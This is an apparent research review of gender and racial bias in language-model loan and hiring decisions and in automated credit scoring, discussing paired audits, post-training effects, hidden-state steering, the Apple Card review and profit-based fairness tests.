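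Three of the six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) showed no significant difference between any of the four groups. Across all six models, only one of the 72 comparisons between women and men was significant. GPT-4o awarded men $128 more than women when the prompt included the name but not the account of the accident.

The remaining differences involved the other two groups. With names present, GPT-4o awarded claimants of unspecified gender $142 to $288 more than others in five comparisons. Without names, this advantage disappeared, and in one of the two versions GPT-4o awarded non-binary claimants $236 more than men. GPT-5 showed only one difference, awarding claimants of unspecified gender $136 more than men in one version.

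Huang and colleagues conclude that an audit comparing only women and men can wrongly certify a model as fair. They are right about GPT-4o, but the names may partly explain the result. Only one name represented each group, so an advantage for unspecified gender that disappears when the name is removed could be an advantage for the name Taylor. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names, which makes such an accident less likely. Deciding an insurance payout is also a different task from deciding a loan, although a lender would face the same question about applicants who leave the gender field blank.

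### Records of real borrowers

Invented files let an auditor control every detail, but they may not resemble the files that a bank receives. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) instead used loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States to test ten open models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and FinMA, a model trained on financial tasks. They compared the models' decisions for the women and the men in the records rather than running a paired audit, so a gap could reflect differences between the women's and the men's finances.

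FinMA showed one of the largest gender gaps. Its approval rates for women and men in the German data differed by 13 percentage points, and by 16 among good borrowers. Azime and colleagues infer from this and similar results that training on financial data can amplify historical gender bias.

The evidence for that is weak. The experiment also included a program that made its decisions at random. In the German data, its approval rates for men and women differed by 15 percentage points, or by 38 points among good borrowers. Both gaps are larger than any language model's. The German test set had only about 200 people, most of them men, so a few decisions about women can change these figures a lot.

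The smallest gaps are no more informative. The base version of Llama 3 8B had a gap of exactly zero in all three countries, but any model that approves or refuses everyone has no gap, and Azime and colleagues report that the models frequently did this. Such decisions are useless for lending. With the data in its default format, none of the ten models predicted as well as logistic regression, a simple statistical method that lenders have used for decades. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

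The format of the data also mattered. The researchers presented the same facts as a list of fields, as a table or as a sentence about "a 32-year-old female". The wording changed both accuracy and the gender gap, and no format was best everywhere. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt generally improved accuracy, but in the Ghanaian data it pushed the gap among good borrowers above 10 points for some formats. (Prompt wording matters for race too: researchers have found racial gaps in models' mortgage advice that some instructions reduce.)

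In a paired audit, Cyberey and colleagues turned 1,000 German borrower profiles into text and changed only the stated gender. Llama 3.1 8B's average probability of answering "bad credit" differed by less than one percentage point between women and men.

### When the model writes the scoring rule

A bank could ask a language model to write a program that scores loan applicants, without showing the model any applicants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o write 100 such programs for each of several prompts. They ran each program on 1,000 German borrowers, then ran it again with each borrower's sex switched. They counted a program as biased if its decision changed for more than 10% of the borrowers.

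| What the prompt told GPT-4o about the nine available items, which included sex | Biased programs |
| --- | --- |
| Use all of them | 62% |
| Choose the ones you think are essential | 21% |
| First decide what a credit assessment needs, then choose | 1% |
| The same, with sex named as a protected attribute | 0% |

Gemini wrote biased programs 32% of the time when told to choose the essential items. Web search lowered GPT-4o's rate on the same prompt from 21% to 5%, but even with search, 59% of its programs were biased when it had to use all the items.

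The prompt that named sex as a protected attribute worked because GPT-4o then tended to leave sex out of the program. A gender-blind program passes this test automatically but may still overestimate women's risk.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A program that changed its decision for 9% of borrowers would count as unbiased, even though that is far more than the effect of gender in the direct loan decisions above. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether the programs favoured women or men.

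If GPT-4o writes a scoring program that adds five points for men, every man gets those points for as long as the bank uses the program. A programmer can see the line that does this and delete it, but can't do the same when a language model judges applicants directly, because the bias is spread across the model's internal numbers.

### Real files and the people who read them

Chupilkin's experiment gave the woman and the man the same income, $50,000. In real lending records, women and men often differ in ways that a lender may lawfully consider. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes loans in which women and men had nearly identical average credit scores (742.6 and 743.7) but differed in income, loan size and debt relative to assets. A model that put too much weight on income could refuse many good female borrowers and still treat the woman and the man in every matched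 pair identically.

The way people write may also matter. In an experiment on financial advice by Choukhmane and colleagues, a prompt's wording affected the recommended share of equities more than its gender label did. The wording of a personal statement in a loan application could have a similar effect, but an experiment that changes only the applicant's name would not measure it.

Starting from real files improves these experiments. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment with eight versions of each real job application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The researchers changed names and other clues in the documents, then checked whether the models could identify the intended race and gender. Comparing versions of the same application separates the effect of the gender signal from differences in qualifications.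 To learn how many women a lender would refuse, an auditor must also run the unaltered files and compare the results with repayment.

A loan officer may then overrule the model. If officers favoured men by 4.4 percentage points, as those in Jung's experiment did, a model that favoured women by two points might not be enough to equalise approval rates.

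## What post-training changes and what stays inside the model

Most recent language models rate a woman slightly above an otherwise identical man when they judge a loan, even though they learn from text in which most jobs appear more often with men than with women. They also still write about male carpenters and female nurses. Both are possible because a model's overall lean towards women is separate from how much that lean varies from job to job. Post-training seems to change the overall lean a good deal and the variation between jobs much less.

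### More women in every job, in the same order

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. They asked each copy to write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender in the prompt, and used another model to classify the worker's gender in each narrative.

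| Stage of post-training | Odds that the worker is a woman, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The intervals overlap, so the rise from one stage to the next is uncertain, but all three copies wrote about women more often than the base model did.

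Multiplying the odds can leave a stereotype almost untouched. Here is what a factor of 3.14 does to three invented starting points:

| | Women before | Women after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carpenters | 2% | 6% |
| Artists | 50% | 76% |
| Nurses | 90% | 97% |

Women gain in every job, and the distance between carpenters and nurses even grows slightly, from 88 points to 91. The real results look much like this. Across all four copies, the odds of a female secretary were more than a thousand times those of a female carpenter. (The statistical model assumes the same factor for every job, but the raw shares also show that male-dominated jobs stayed the least likely to have a woman in them.)

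The source of the shift is unclear. In the example answers used for the first stage, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the result. The prompts may explain part of it, since the base model continued a first-person description while the others followed an instruction. The earlier research on an older OLMo model had the same problem.

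### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

The largest comparison of decisions before and after post-training concerns hiring, not lending. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models each make 70,800 choices between two résumés for a given job description. The jobs came from 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. Every résumé stated the candidate's gender and race and whether they reported a disability. The candidates also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic affected the choice.

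The 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. This means they would pick a woman over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100, compared with 50.6 for the nine base models. Human employers in field experiments also favour women slightly, by about 4%, but respond to Black applicants 32% less often and to disabled applicants 41% less often.

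The researchers also had the base versions of ten of the post-trained models. Post-training raised women's advantage by 396% and Black candidates' advantage by 413%, and increased the penalty for disability by 152%. But it also raised the weight of almost everything else on the résumé. In the table below, a weight of 0.1 means the item increases a candidate's odds by about 10%.

| Item on the résumé | Weight in base models | Weight after post-training | Ratio |
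| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Higher general skills | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Higher grades | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |

Base models choose almost at random. In these models, being a woman helped a candidate as much as 1.2 extra years of education did, and after post-training the figure was 1.3 years. So most of the fivefold increase comes from models starting to use the résumé at all, including the gender on it. Relative to qualifications, the disability penalty shrank. Post-training still wasn't neutral, because teaching the models to judge only what matters for the job would have raised the weights on qualifications but not the weight on gender.

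Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, which teach the model to handle harmful or sensitive requests. Examples that argue for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. A model trained on many arguments for treating women fairly might well learn to favour them, which would fit with the finding that simple word counts don't explain the shift. But the comparison covers only three groups and one family of models, so this explanation is plausible but tentative.

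They also found that women's advantage in post-trained models fell from about 15% to about 10% when a résumé showed no work experience. A short credit history may have the same effect in lending, but this is an open question.

### Stereotypes that depend on the question

Some researchers argue that post-training teaches models to recognise a bias test. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools, gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts in seven formats. Some formats openly asked the model to choose between groups, for example whether a man or a woman should lead a team. Others were less obvious, such as asking the model to fill in a blank or finish a sentence. According to the abstract, models counter stereotypes in the open formats and reproduce them in the others.

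The detailed results are more mixed than the headline claim. When asked to make a decision about two groups, the models refused 16% of the time on average, and 98% of the answers they gave matched the stereotype. When finishing sentences, they refused less often (10%), but a smaller share of their answers was stereotyped (82%). GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the decisions and gave the stereotyped answer to all the rest, so roughly 77% of its responses were stereotyped even if every refusal counts as a success. For sentences, the figure was about 56%, so the model stereotyped more often in decisions than in sentences, the reverse of the headline claim.

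One open format does support it. When asked which of two statements about different groups was more plausible, the models chose the stereotyped one 54% of the time, close to an even split, and often added a warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 16% of the time. These figures combine nine kinds of group, including caste, religion and political party, so they don't describe gender alone. Kumar and colleagues also tested no base models, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the format.

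Models can follow stereotypes in 98% of these decisions and still slightly favour women in loan decisions, because a question about whether a man or a woman should lead gives them little to base an answer on except the stereotype, whereas a loan file describes the applicant's finances.

The direction of the bias also varies with the topic. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports that, in advice about conflicts between people, post-trained models often framed men's behaviour in more punitive terms than base models did, while they continued to discuss women's behaviour in therapeutic terms.

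### Hidden states and steering

Researchers examine a model's hidden states to see what it retains when its answers look fair. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. The hidden state at the final token of a loan prompt contains information from the whole application, and the model calculates its answer from that token's hidden state after the last layer.

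Tripathy and Buckmann used hidden states to study race in mortgage decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for a name typical of Black or white Americans. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs. The model approved the application with the white name in 12 of them and the one with the Black name in 10, which is about what chance would produce.

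They then looked inside the model in four steps:

1. They ran both versions of each application through the model and recorded the final token's hidden state after each of the 48 layers.
2. At each layer, they subtracted the white-name state from the Black-name state and averaged the result over all pairs. This gave a list of numbers, the average gap.
3. They ran some of the applications again and, at one chosen layer, added a multiple of the gap to the hidden state or subtracted it. This is called steering.
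4. They let the remaining layers finish the calculation and checked whether the decision had changed.

The length of the gap grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses. But the gap was only about 1% of the size of the hidden states at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it mostly grew in proportion to them.

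The researchers steered the model's internal representations of 32 approved applications with white names toward Black names. At the highest strength, in layers 18 to 24, nearly all became denials. Steering approved applications with Black names toward white names changed few decisions, and steering denied applications in either direction produced few approvals.

The asymmetry was reversed in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, where steering mainly changed decisions on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering gave no reliable result because the model stopped giving clear answers. So there is no general rule about which group the hidden signal would hurt.

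Steering is an artificial intervention, as a toy example shows. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (100, 50) for white names and (101, 49) for Black names. The difference is (1, −1). Adding it once to the white-name average gives the Black-name average, but adding it 40 times gives (140, 10), which is far from both.

Changing the name on a real application adds the gap about once, and the paired audit had already found that this makes no measurable difference. Tripathy and Buckmann's pushes ranged from five to 40 times the gap. Each gap is about 1% of the hidden state, so the strongest push came to about 40%, which is more than any applicant's name would add.

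A control experiment tested whether the effect was just a reaction to different names. When both names in each pair came from the same racial group, adding the gap between them changed far fewer decisions. But that gap was also much smaller, so multiplying it by 40 made a smaller change inside the model. A random vector of the same magnitude as the racial gap would have been a better comparison.

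The researchers also tried to trace the signal with sparse autoencoders, tools designed to break hidden states into recognisable features. They found no features that corresponded to race. The information may be spread across many features, or the tools may be too coarse to pick it out. They also couldn't determine what post-training had contributed, because the base version of Gemma approved every application regardless of risk.

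### Gender inside the model

The mortgage experiments varied only race. For gender, some of the clearest evidence comes from models that take images as well as text. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) reports tests of four such models on pictures of workers whose faces and other signs of gender were hidden. Three of the models almost never mentioned a gender when asked what the person was doing, but all four mostly answered "male" when asked to guess "male" or "female", even for many jobs held mostly by women. About 92% of American hairdressers are women, but the models called the hairdresser male in 88–97% of the pictures.

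The researchers compared the hidden states for parts of each picture with those for gendered words such as "mother" and "husband". For firefighters and construction workers, the states were closer to male words throughout the model. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, they were closer to female words in the middle layers, but this difference faded or reversed near the end, and the answer was usually "male". The base version of one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, had a weaker form of the same pattern, so post-training seems to have strengthened the pattern, not created it.

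Marin-Llobet and colleagues also steered the model. Adding a female direction to the hidden states changed "male" answers to "female" ones, while adding a random direction of matched size did not. This is stronger evidence that the model uses gender information than the mortgage experiments provide. The finding may not carry over to written loan files, because when the model received only the name of a female-dominated job, with no picture, the female association grew towards the end instead of fading.

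In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) took three post-trained models, trained them further on examples meant to reduce gender bias, and had them continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse". On a scale from −1 (always male) to +1 (always female), Llama 3.1 8B's score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17. Its hidden states still separated male-dominated from female-dominated jobs, though a little less than before.

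Bouchouchi and colleagues measured internal associations and biased behaviour with the same prompts and, unlike Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, found a strong connection between them. Jobs whose hidden states leaned further towards women were also given more female characters. When they removed the gender direction from the original model's hidden states, the spread between jobs fell from 0.44 to 0.08, so the model was relying on gender information when it wrote.

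Their further training also failed in an ordinary task. It reduced bias in short reading exercises for language learners but not in bedtime stories.

Stereotypes appear early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved copies of language models, using sentences that match or contradict a stereotype. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed fairly stable through post-training. The preference was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text.

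Yahia and colleagues tested whether post-training replaces the underlying associations. They added random noise to the words that named a group, which weakened the model's preference, and then restored a hidden state from a run without the noise. States from the base model brought the preference back about as well as the post-trained model's own states did. The models tested were small by current standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the larger Olmo 3 7B, *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the neurons linked to bias had nearly the same distribution across eight copies saved during post-training.

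Post-training can still change how a model uses the associations it learned in pretraining. In Olmo 3 32B, Wang and colleagues switched a job candidate's label from "male" to "female" and measured how far this moved each hidden state towards choosing that candidate. The base and post-trained versions barely differed in the early layers, but in the deeper layers the label moved the post-trained version further towards hiring her than it moved the base version. This difference appeared without artificially steering the model, and it fits the wider pattern in which the associations remain after post-training but their effect on the answer changes.

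### Whether a hidden association matters to a borrower

Tripathy and Buckmann consider suppressed bias a continuing risk. They recommend that regulators not rely on paired audits alone, but also have vendors show that injecting a group's gap into the hidden states doesn't systematically change decisions. Researchers have also found that deliberately manipulating a model can bring suppressed bias back. In the bedtime stories, the bias appeared in ordinary use, without anyone trying to provoke it.

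A model has to encode gender to refer to Maria as "she" in a loan summary, or to notice that a lending policy treats women unfairly. *Aligned but Blind* (2025), which studied race, warns that training a model to suppress sensitive concepts can make it worse at detecting bias. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether removing such information would be desirable. If changing the applicant's name makes no difference to a model's decisions on realistic files, it is hard to say whom its information about gender has harmed.

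For a lender that uses a model's answers unaltered, this second view is more convincing, because a paired audit measures what happens to applicants and steering at 40 times the natural gap does not. The kind of vendor test that Tripathy and Buckmann propose would be more useful if it kept the steering close to the natural size and included random steering for comparison. But a passed audit holds only for the model, prompt and type of file tested. A new prompt could make the model use information that it did not use before.

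The hidden information matters more if the lender does more than read the model's answers. It might use the hidden states as variables in a conventional credit-risk model, bypassing the last layers, where some models suppress the difference. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out that image search and automated screening systems already reuse internal representations this way. Or the lender might train the language model further on its own past loans. In both cases, the hidden states can act as a proxy for gender. If the files include first names, they are probably a much better proxy than the columns of the Taiwanese credit-card data. The finished system could then pick up any bias against women in the lender's records, even though the original model had passed its audit.

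## What the records of automated lenders show

The automated lenders that researchers have studied use credit-risk models, not general-purpose ones, so findings about them don't automatically apply to language models. But lending records can show who repaid, which is a big advantage over paired audits.

### What New York examined in the Apple Card case

After the complaint about a twentyfold gap between two spouses' Apple Card limits, a co-founder of Apple tweeted that he had also received far better terms than his wife, although they held their assets jointly. Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files again and within days raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'. But the New York State Department of Financial Services found no evidence of unlawful discrimination.

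The Department reviewed several thousand pages of records and found no sign that the bank deliberately judged women by a different standard, such as a policy of giving them lower limits. It also ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic while holding others fixed, on applications from the card's launch in August 2019 until the complaints that November. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

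The bank also had to explain its decision on each person who complained to the Department. Each time, it could point to ordinary reasons such as credit score, income, debt or missed payments. Many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. Applicants could count a spouse's income as well as their own, but the bank judged each spouse on a separate credit file.

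The Department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. At first, customers had to wait six months before they could appeal against their limit. The Department also warned that its finding doesn't show that women have equal access to credit in general, and noted that the people who complained tended to have good access to credit elsewhere. The finding may not apply to the card in future, because JPMorgan Chase is preparing to take over as the issuer, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave* (2026).

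### Credit limits beyond one card

Across American credit cards, the gap in limits also looks small, and its direction depends on which factors one holds equal. In *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits*, Blascak and Tranfaglia (2021) took people's gender from mortgage applications and linked the applications to credit bureau files, which don't record it. The main sample in their November 2025 revision is 530,122 people who had taken out a mortgage without a co-borrower. They calculated the total limit each person had on bank-issued cards two years later.

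| What the comparison holds equal | Women's average total limit minus men's |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | about −$1,500 |
| Income, credit score, number of cards, age, race, state and other factors | −$1,312 |
| The same factors except income | −$3,218 |
| The same factors except number of cards | +$317 |

The headline figure is the second one, a gap of about $1,300 in men's favour (4.5% of men's average limit) between women and men who hold the same number of cards. Women hold slightly more cards than men (3.38 against 3.22), with a lower average limit on each. Without the adjustment for number of cards, women's average total limit is slightly higher than men's.

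Blascak and Tranfaglia include the number of cards because lenders consider existing cards when they set a new limit. That makes sense for measuring how generous lenders are on each card. But a woman might open an extra card because the limit on her first one was low. The last row is arguably a better measure of how much credit she can draw on in total.

The average gap of $1,300 mostly reflects people with very high limits. At the 90th percentile of total limits, men's limits were more than $3,400 higher than women's in most years. At the median and below, women's limits were about $100 to $300 higher than men's, although this varied over time, and in 2006 men's were still higher at the median.

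Blascak and Tranfaglia found that differences between women's and men's characteristics account for about 11% of the gap. About 88% arises because the same characteristics go with different limits for women and men. Suppose, for example, that each point of credit score above 600 goes with $100 of credit for a man and $95 for a woman. A man and a woman who both score 760 would then have limits of $16,000 and $15,200.

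This gap may not be due to discrimination, because the data don't include current income, employment, education or marital status. They also reflect many years of decisions by both borrowers and lenders. In counties with mass layoffs, in which more men than women usually lose their jobs, the gap shrank to about $280 and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that missing information about jobs and income explains part of it. Mailed card offers measure lenders' willingness to supply credit more directly. Women received slightly fewer offers than men, but among people with a mortgage, the offers to women advertised higher limits.

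The sample leaves out joint mortgages and wives whose husbands were the sole borrowers, so it provides little evidence about couples like those who complained about the Apple Card.

Blascak and Tranfaglia consider unequal treatment an unlikely explanation, partly because card companies now automate most of these decisions. Automation makes it harder for an employee to favour men, but a model can still estimate women's risk wrongly. Detecting such errors requires data on repayment.

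### A test based on profit

An American online lending platform gave Coots and colleagues every variable that its model used to assess borrowers, along with monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. Outside researchers rarely see such data. The platform approves and prices its loans without human involvement. Because it is not allowed to ask for an applicant's gender, it estimated gender from first names for the audit.

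The researchers used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed decades ago. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, loans to women should be about as profitable as loans to men. If loans to women are consistently more profitable, women are paying too much for the risk they pose.

The borrowers with short credit files from earlier show how this works. Suppose the lender accepts all of them at the rate its gender-blind model implies:

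| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated risk of default | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Interest rate | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| True risk of default | 8% | 12% |
| Lender's return | 6.3% | 3.4% |

With 80% of the loans going to men, the lender earns 4% overall, exactly what it needs to break even. It could not detect the error from its total profits, but the overcharge is obvious once it separates the returns by gender.

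Coots and colleagues measured the real platform's profit as the annualised internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate that makes the repayments, allowing for when they arrived, worth the sum lent. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%, and women's loans also earned more within each racial group. On the average woman's loan of about $9,400, repaid on schedule over three years, a difference of 0.8 percentage points a year comes to roughly $125.

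Women on the platform paid an average interest rate of 19.6% and men paid 19.7%, but 10.5% of the women defaulted, compared with 11.8% of the men. Women were therefore paying nearly the same rate for less risk, which the interest rates alone would not have revealed.

Comparing men's and women's default rates alone can be misleading even when a lender makes no mistakes, a problem called inframarginality. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk of default exactly and refuses anyone above 10%. Half of the women it approves have a 2% risk and half have 6%, while half of the approved men have 6% and half have 10%. The men will default at twice the women's rate, 8% against 4%, although the lender holds both to the same cut-off.

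Comparing profits largely avoids this problem because the interest rate rises with the risk. Under the break-even formula, this lender would charge 5.3% to a borrower with a 2% risk of default and 11.1% to one with a 10% risk, and expect to earn 4% on both loans. The men would still default more often, but loans to them would be no less profitable.

### Other explanations for the profit gap

This platform set higher target returns on loans to riskier borrowers, to compensate for the risk, and shared those targets with the researchers. If women had been the riskier borrowers, higher returns on their loans could have been deliberate and had nothing to do with gender.

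Men were riskier borrowers. The platform lost a larger share of the money it lent to them, and its average target return was higher for men. Accurate pricing would therefore have made loans to men slightly more profitable than loans to women, so the 0.8-point gap may understate how much women overpaid relative to men.

Men might also have been better at shopping around. If they turned down expensive offers more often than women did, the loans they accepted would be cheaper and so less profitable. A second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 shows some sign of this, as 13.8% of approved men accepted the platform's offer, compared with 15.4% of approved women.

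To test whether shopping could explain the gap, Coots and colleagues estimated how a loan's return depends on the borrower's risk, the amount and the interest rate. They then calculated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for. Loans to men would still have earned less. This check is weaker than the main result because it requires predicting returns on loans that people never took out, but it makes shopping an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

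The platform would not share its risk scores, so the researchers built a gender-blind model from the same variables and compared its predictions with actual defaults. The model was well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated risk for women.

This was only a reconstruction, and the platform's model might have behaved differently. Coots and colleagues therefore also compared women and men who paid the same interest rate. The platform sets the rate largely by its estimate of risk, so people with the same rate should default equally often. Women defaulted slightly less, which suggests that the real model makes the same mistake. A regulator could run this check without seeing a lender's model.

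The model overestimated women's risk but was well calibrated for men. If it was right on average, it must have underestimated the risk of some other group. That group may be the 17% of borrowers whose gender the platform couldn't infer from their names, who defaulted more often (12.3%) than either women or men.

Nobody knows exactly why the model misjudges women. Coots and colleagues suggest that the permitted variables omit something relevant to repayment, such as relatives or friends who can help a borrower through a bad month. Leaving out a characteristic such as sex or race doesn't always hurt the disadvantaged group. The same model did not use race either, and it underestimated the risk for Black borrowers, whose loans returned only 7.7%.

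### What a gender-aware model would change

The researchers built a second model that also used the estimated probabilities of each borrower's gender and race. Its predictions matched actual default rates for both women and men. On the platform's later applications, they estimated that switching to it would have these effects:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | up about 1.5 percentage points | down about 0.5 points |
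| Average interest rate | roughly unchanged | up 0.3 points |

The platform may have been overcharging women even though their average rate would stay the same. The newly approved women may be close to the cut-off and so pay high rates, which would offset reductions for the others. The figures also can't isolate the effect of gender, because the second model added race at the same time.

The two models were almost equally good at telling defaulters from repayers. The AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, was 0.665 for the first and 0.667 for the second. A developer who looked only at this number would see no reason to prefer the second model, although it removes the error for women. American law would bar a lender from using the second model anyway.

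The profit test covers only the loans that a lender makes, a large limitation that Coots and colleagues acknowledge. If a lender turned away half of all creditworthy women at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, its returns would still look fair. The result also comes from a single platform and loans made in 2019. Guessing gender from names probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because some women are counted as men and some men as women.

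### How New York and the profit test can both be right

New York's finding doesn't conflict with that of Coots and colleagues, because the two tests answer different questions.

A gender-blind model gives the same answer to applicants with identical files, so a regression that adjusts for everything the model uses should find no effect of gender. Coots and colleagues point out that this would be the correct result. It would show that the lender isn't using gender, either openly or by departing from its own rules. But the regression can't show whether men and women with identical files are equally likely to default.

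The lender with the short-file borrowers passes a comparison like New York's, since every woman pays the same 12.1% as a man with the same file. It fails the profit test because the women are less likely to default than those men. You can only discover this by tracking who repays the loans.

None of this shows that Goldman Sachs's model overestimated women's risk. Credit cards differ from fixed-term loans, and a model with other variables might not have this problem. The applications in New York's dataset came from the card's first three months, when few customers would have had time to default, so they alone couldn't have answered the question. Answering it would require comparing the later repayments of women and men who received similar limits and interest rates.

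The Department's explanation for the couples, that the spouses had separate credit files, also doesn't rule out this kind of error. Separate files could even be one of its causes. If women with thin files have helped to pay off a mortgage in a spouse's name more often than men with thin files, the women's files will understate how reliable they are. Even if the bank followed its policy exactly in each case, it would still have overestimated these women's risk.

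### Scores that are too low, and scores that are too vague

Credit bureau scores may contain a similar error. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) describes a study of American subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records. Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang of the University of Illinois found that women's scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than men's, after adjusting for payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history and other risk variables. Women generally defaulted no more often than men with the same score.

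The finding about defaults matters most because lower scores for women would be accurate if the women also defaulted more. The scores can't lawfully take gender into account, so the 6 to 8 points presumably come from details in the credit files that the adjustment missed. If those details predicted default equally well for both genders, women and men with the same score would default equally often. Where women default less often, the score overstates their risk. Since the finding is that women default "as often or less often", the scores may have no such error for some types of loan.

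Liu says that even this modest difference can raise a woman's interest rates and lower her credit limits over many rounds of borrowing.

Liu and Liang also found that the scores were slightly worse at predicting default among women than among men. Lee and Yang (2024) offer an explanation for this sort of problem. Women deal less with formal financial institutions, so their credit histories are thinner and their scores are less precise or missing.

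A vague score can harm women even if it isn't too pessimistic on average. Suppose half of a group of women have a 4% risk of default and the other half have 16%. A lender with a cut-off of 8% would approve the first half if it could tell them apart. If their files are too thin for that, the best estimate for each woman is 10%, and the lender refuses them all. That estimate is perfectly calibrated for the group, so the calibration check that exposed the platform's error wouldn't detect a problem. The lender needs more information about each woman, and adding her gender to the model wouldn't help.

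### Loan officers against an automatic rule in Peru

A flawed model may still treat women better than the people it replaces. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) studies a pilot at a large Peruvian bank in 2012 and 2013. Small-business owners who applied for a loan used a tablet to answer questions designed to measure their personality, intelligence and integrity. The software turned the answers into a score meant to predict repayment.

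Applicants above a threshold automatically received an offer, and the score determined the size of the loan. For those below it, a loan officer reviewed the application, visited the business and had more freedom over the amount. People just above and just below the threshold should be very similar, so comparing them shows what difference the officer makes. Arraiz and colleagues' estimates, before adjusting for the applicants' characteristics, imply the following rates:

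| | Officer decides: women | Officer decides: men | Automatic: women | Automatic: men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received an offer from the bank | 77% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Took out a new loan from any lender within six months | 28% | 48% | 55% | 54% |
| Had overdue debt two years later | 5.5% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

Officers made offers to women about as often as to men, but far fewer women went on to borrow. Arraiz and colleagues say this was likely because the officers offered women smaller loans. The researchers didn't see the offers themselves, so they looked at the actual loans. Below the threshold, they report, women's loans were 61% smaller than men's.

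That percentage is too high, because the regression used the logarithm of the loan amount, where a coefficient of −0.61 corresponds to a reduction of about 45%. The estimate is also imprecise, since it is based on only 187 borrowers, counting both sides of the threshold. By the same calculation, women's loans above the threshold were still about 19% smaller, though not significantly so in statistical terms. The evidence that the automatic rule closed the gap in loan size is therefore weak. The evidence that it increased borrowing is stronger, since the share of women who took out a loan nearly doubled at the threshold.

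The officers may not have been typical. The bank was new to small-business lending, so its staff probably had little experience with it. In the year before the pilot, there was no gender gap in the same applicants' borrowing from other lenders. Automatic approval might achieve less at a bank with experienced officers. Arraiz and colleagues also cite American research in which approval rates rose for both women and men, possibly more for women, after banks adopted algorithms.

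The scoring tool didn't learn from this bank's past decisions, so it couldn't have picked up any preferences the Peruvian officers had. This was an advantage over many credit-risk models. Its developers had built the first version from 920 tests in Africa, comparing borrowers who defaulted with those who repaid, and owners of more profitable businesses with owners of less profitable ones.

Automatic approval didn't lead to more defaults. Arraiz and colleagues use the repayment figures mainly to reject the idea that officers were right to be more cautious with women, but the figures also suggest that the score overestimated women's risk relative to men's, much as the American platform's model did. Just above the threshold, women and men had similar scores and borrowed about equally often, yet the women were much less likely to fall behind on repayments. The numbers are small, and women's somewhat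 smaller loans might explain part of the difference. Still, the automatic rule may have removed the officers' bias but kept a bias in the score, so that a woman just below the threshold could have been a better risk than a man just above it.

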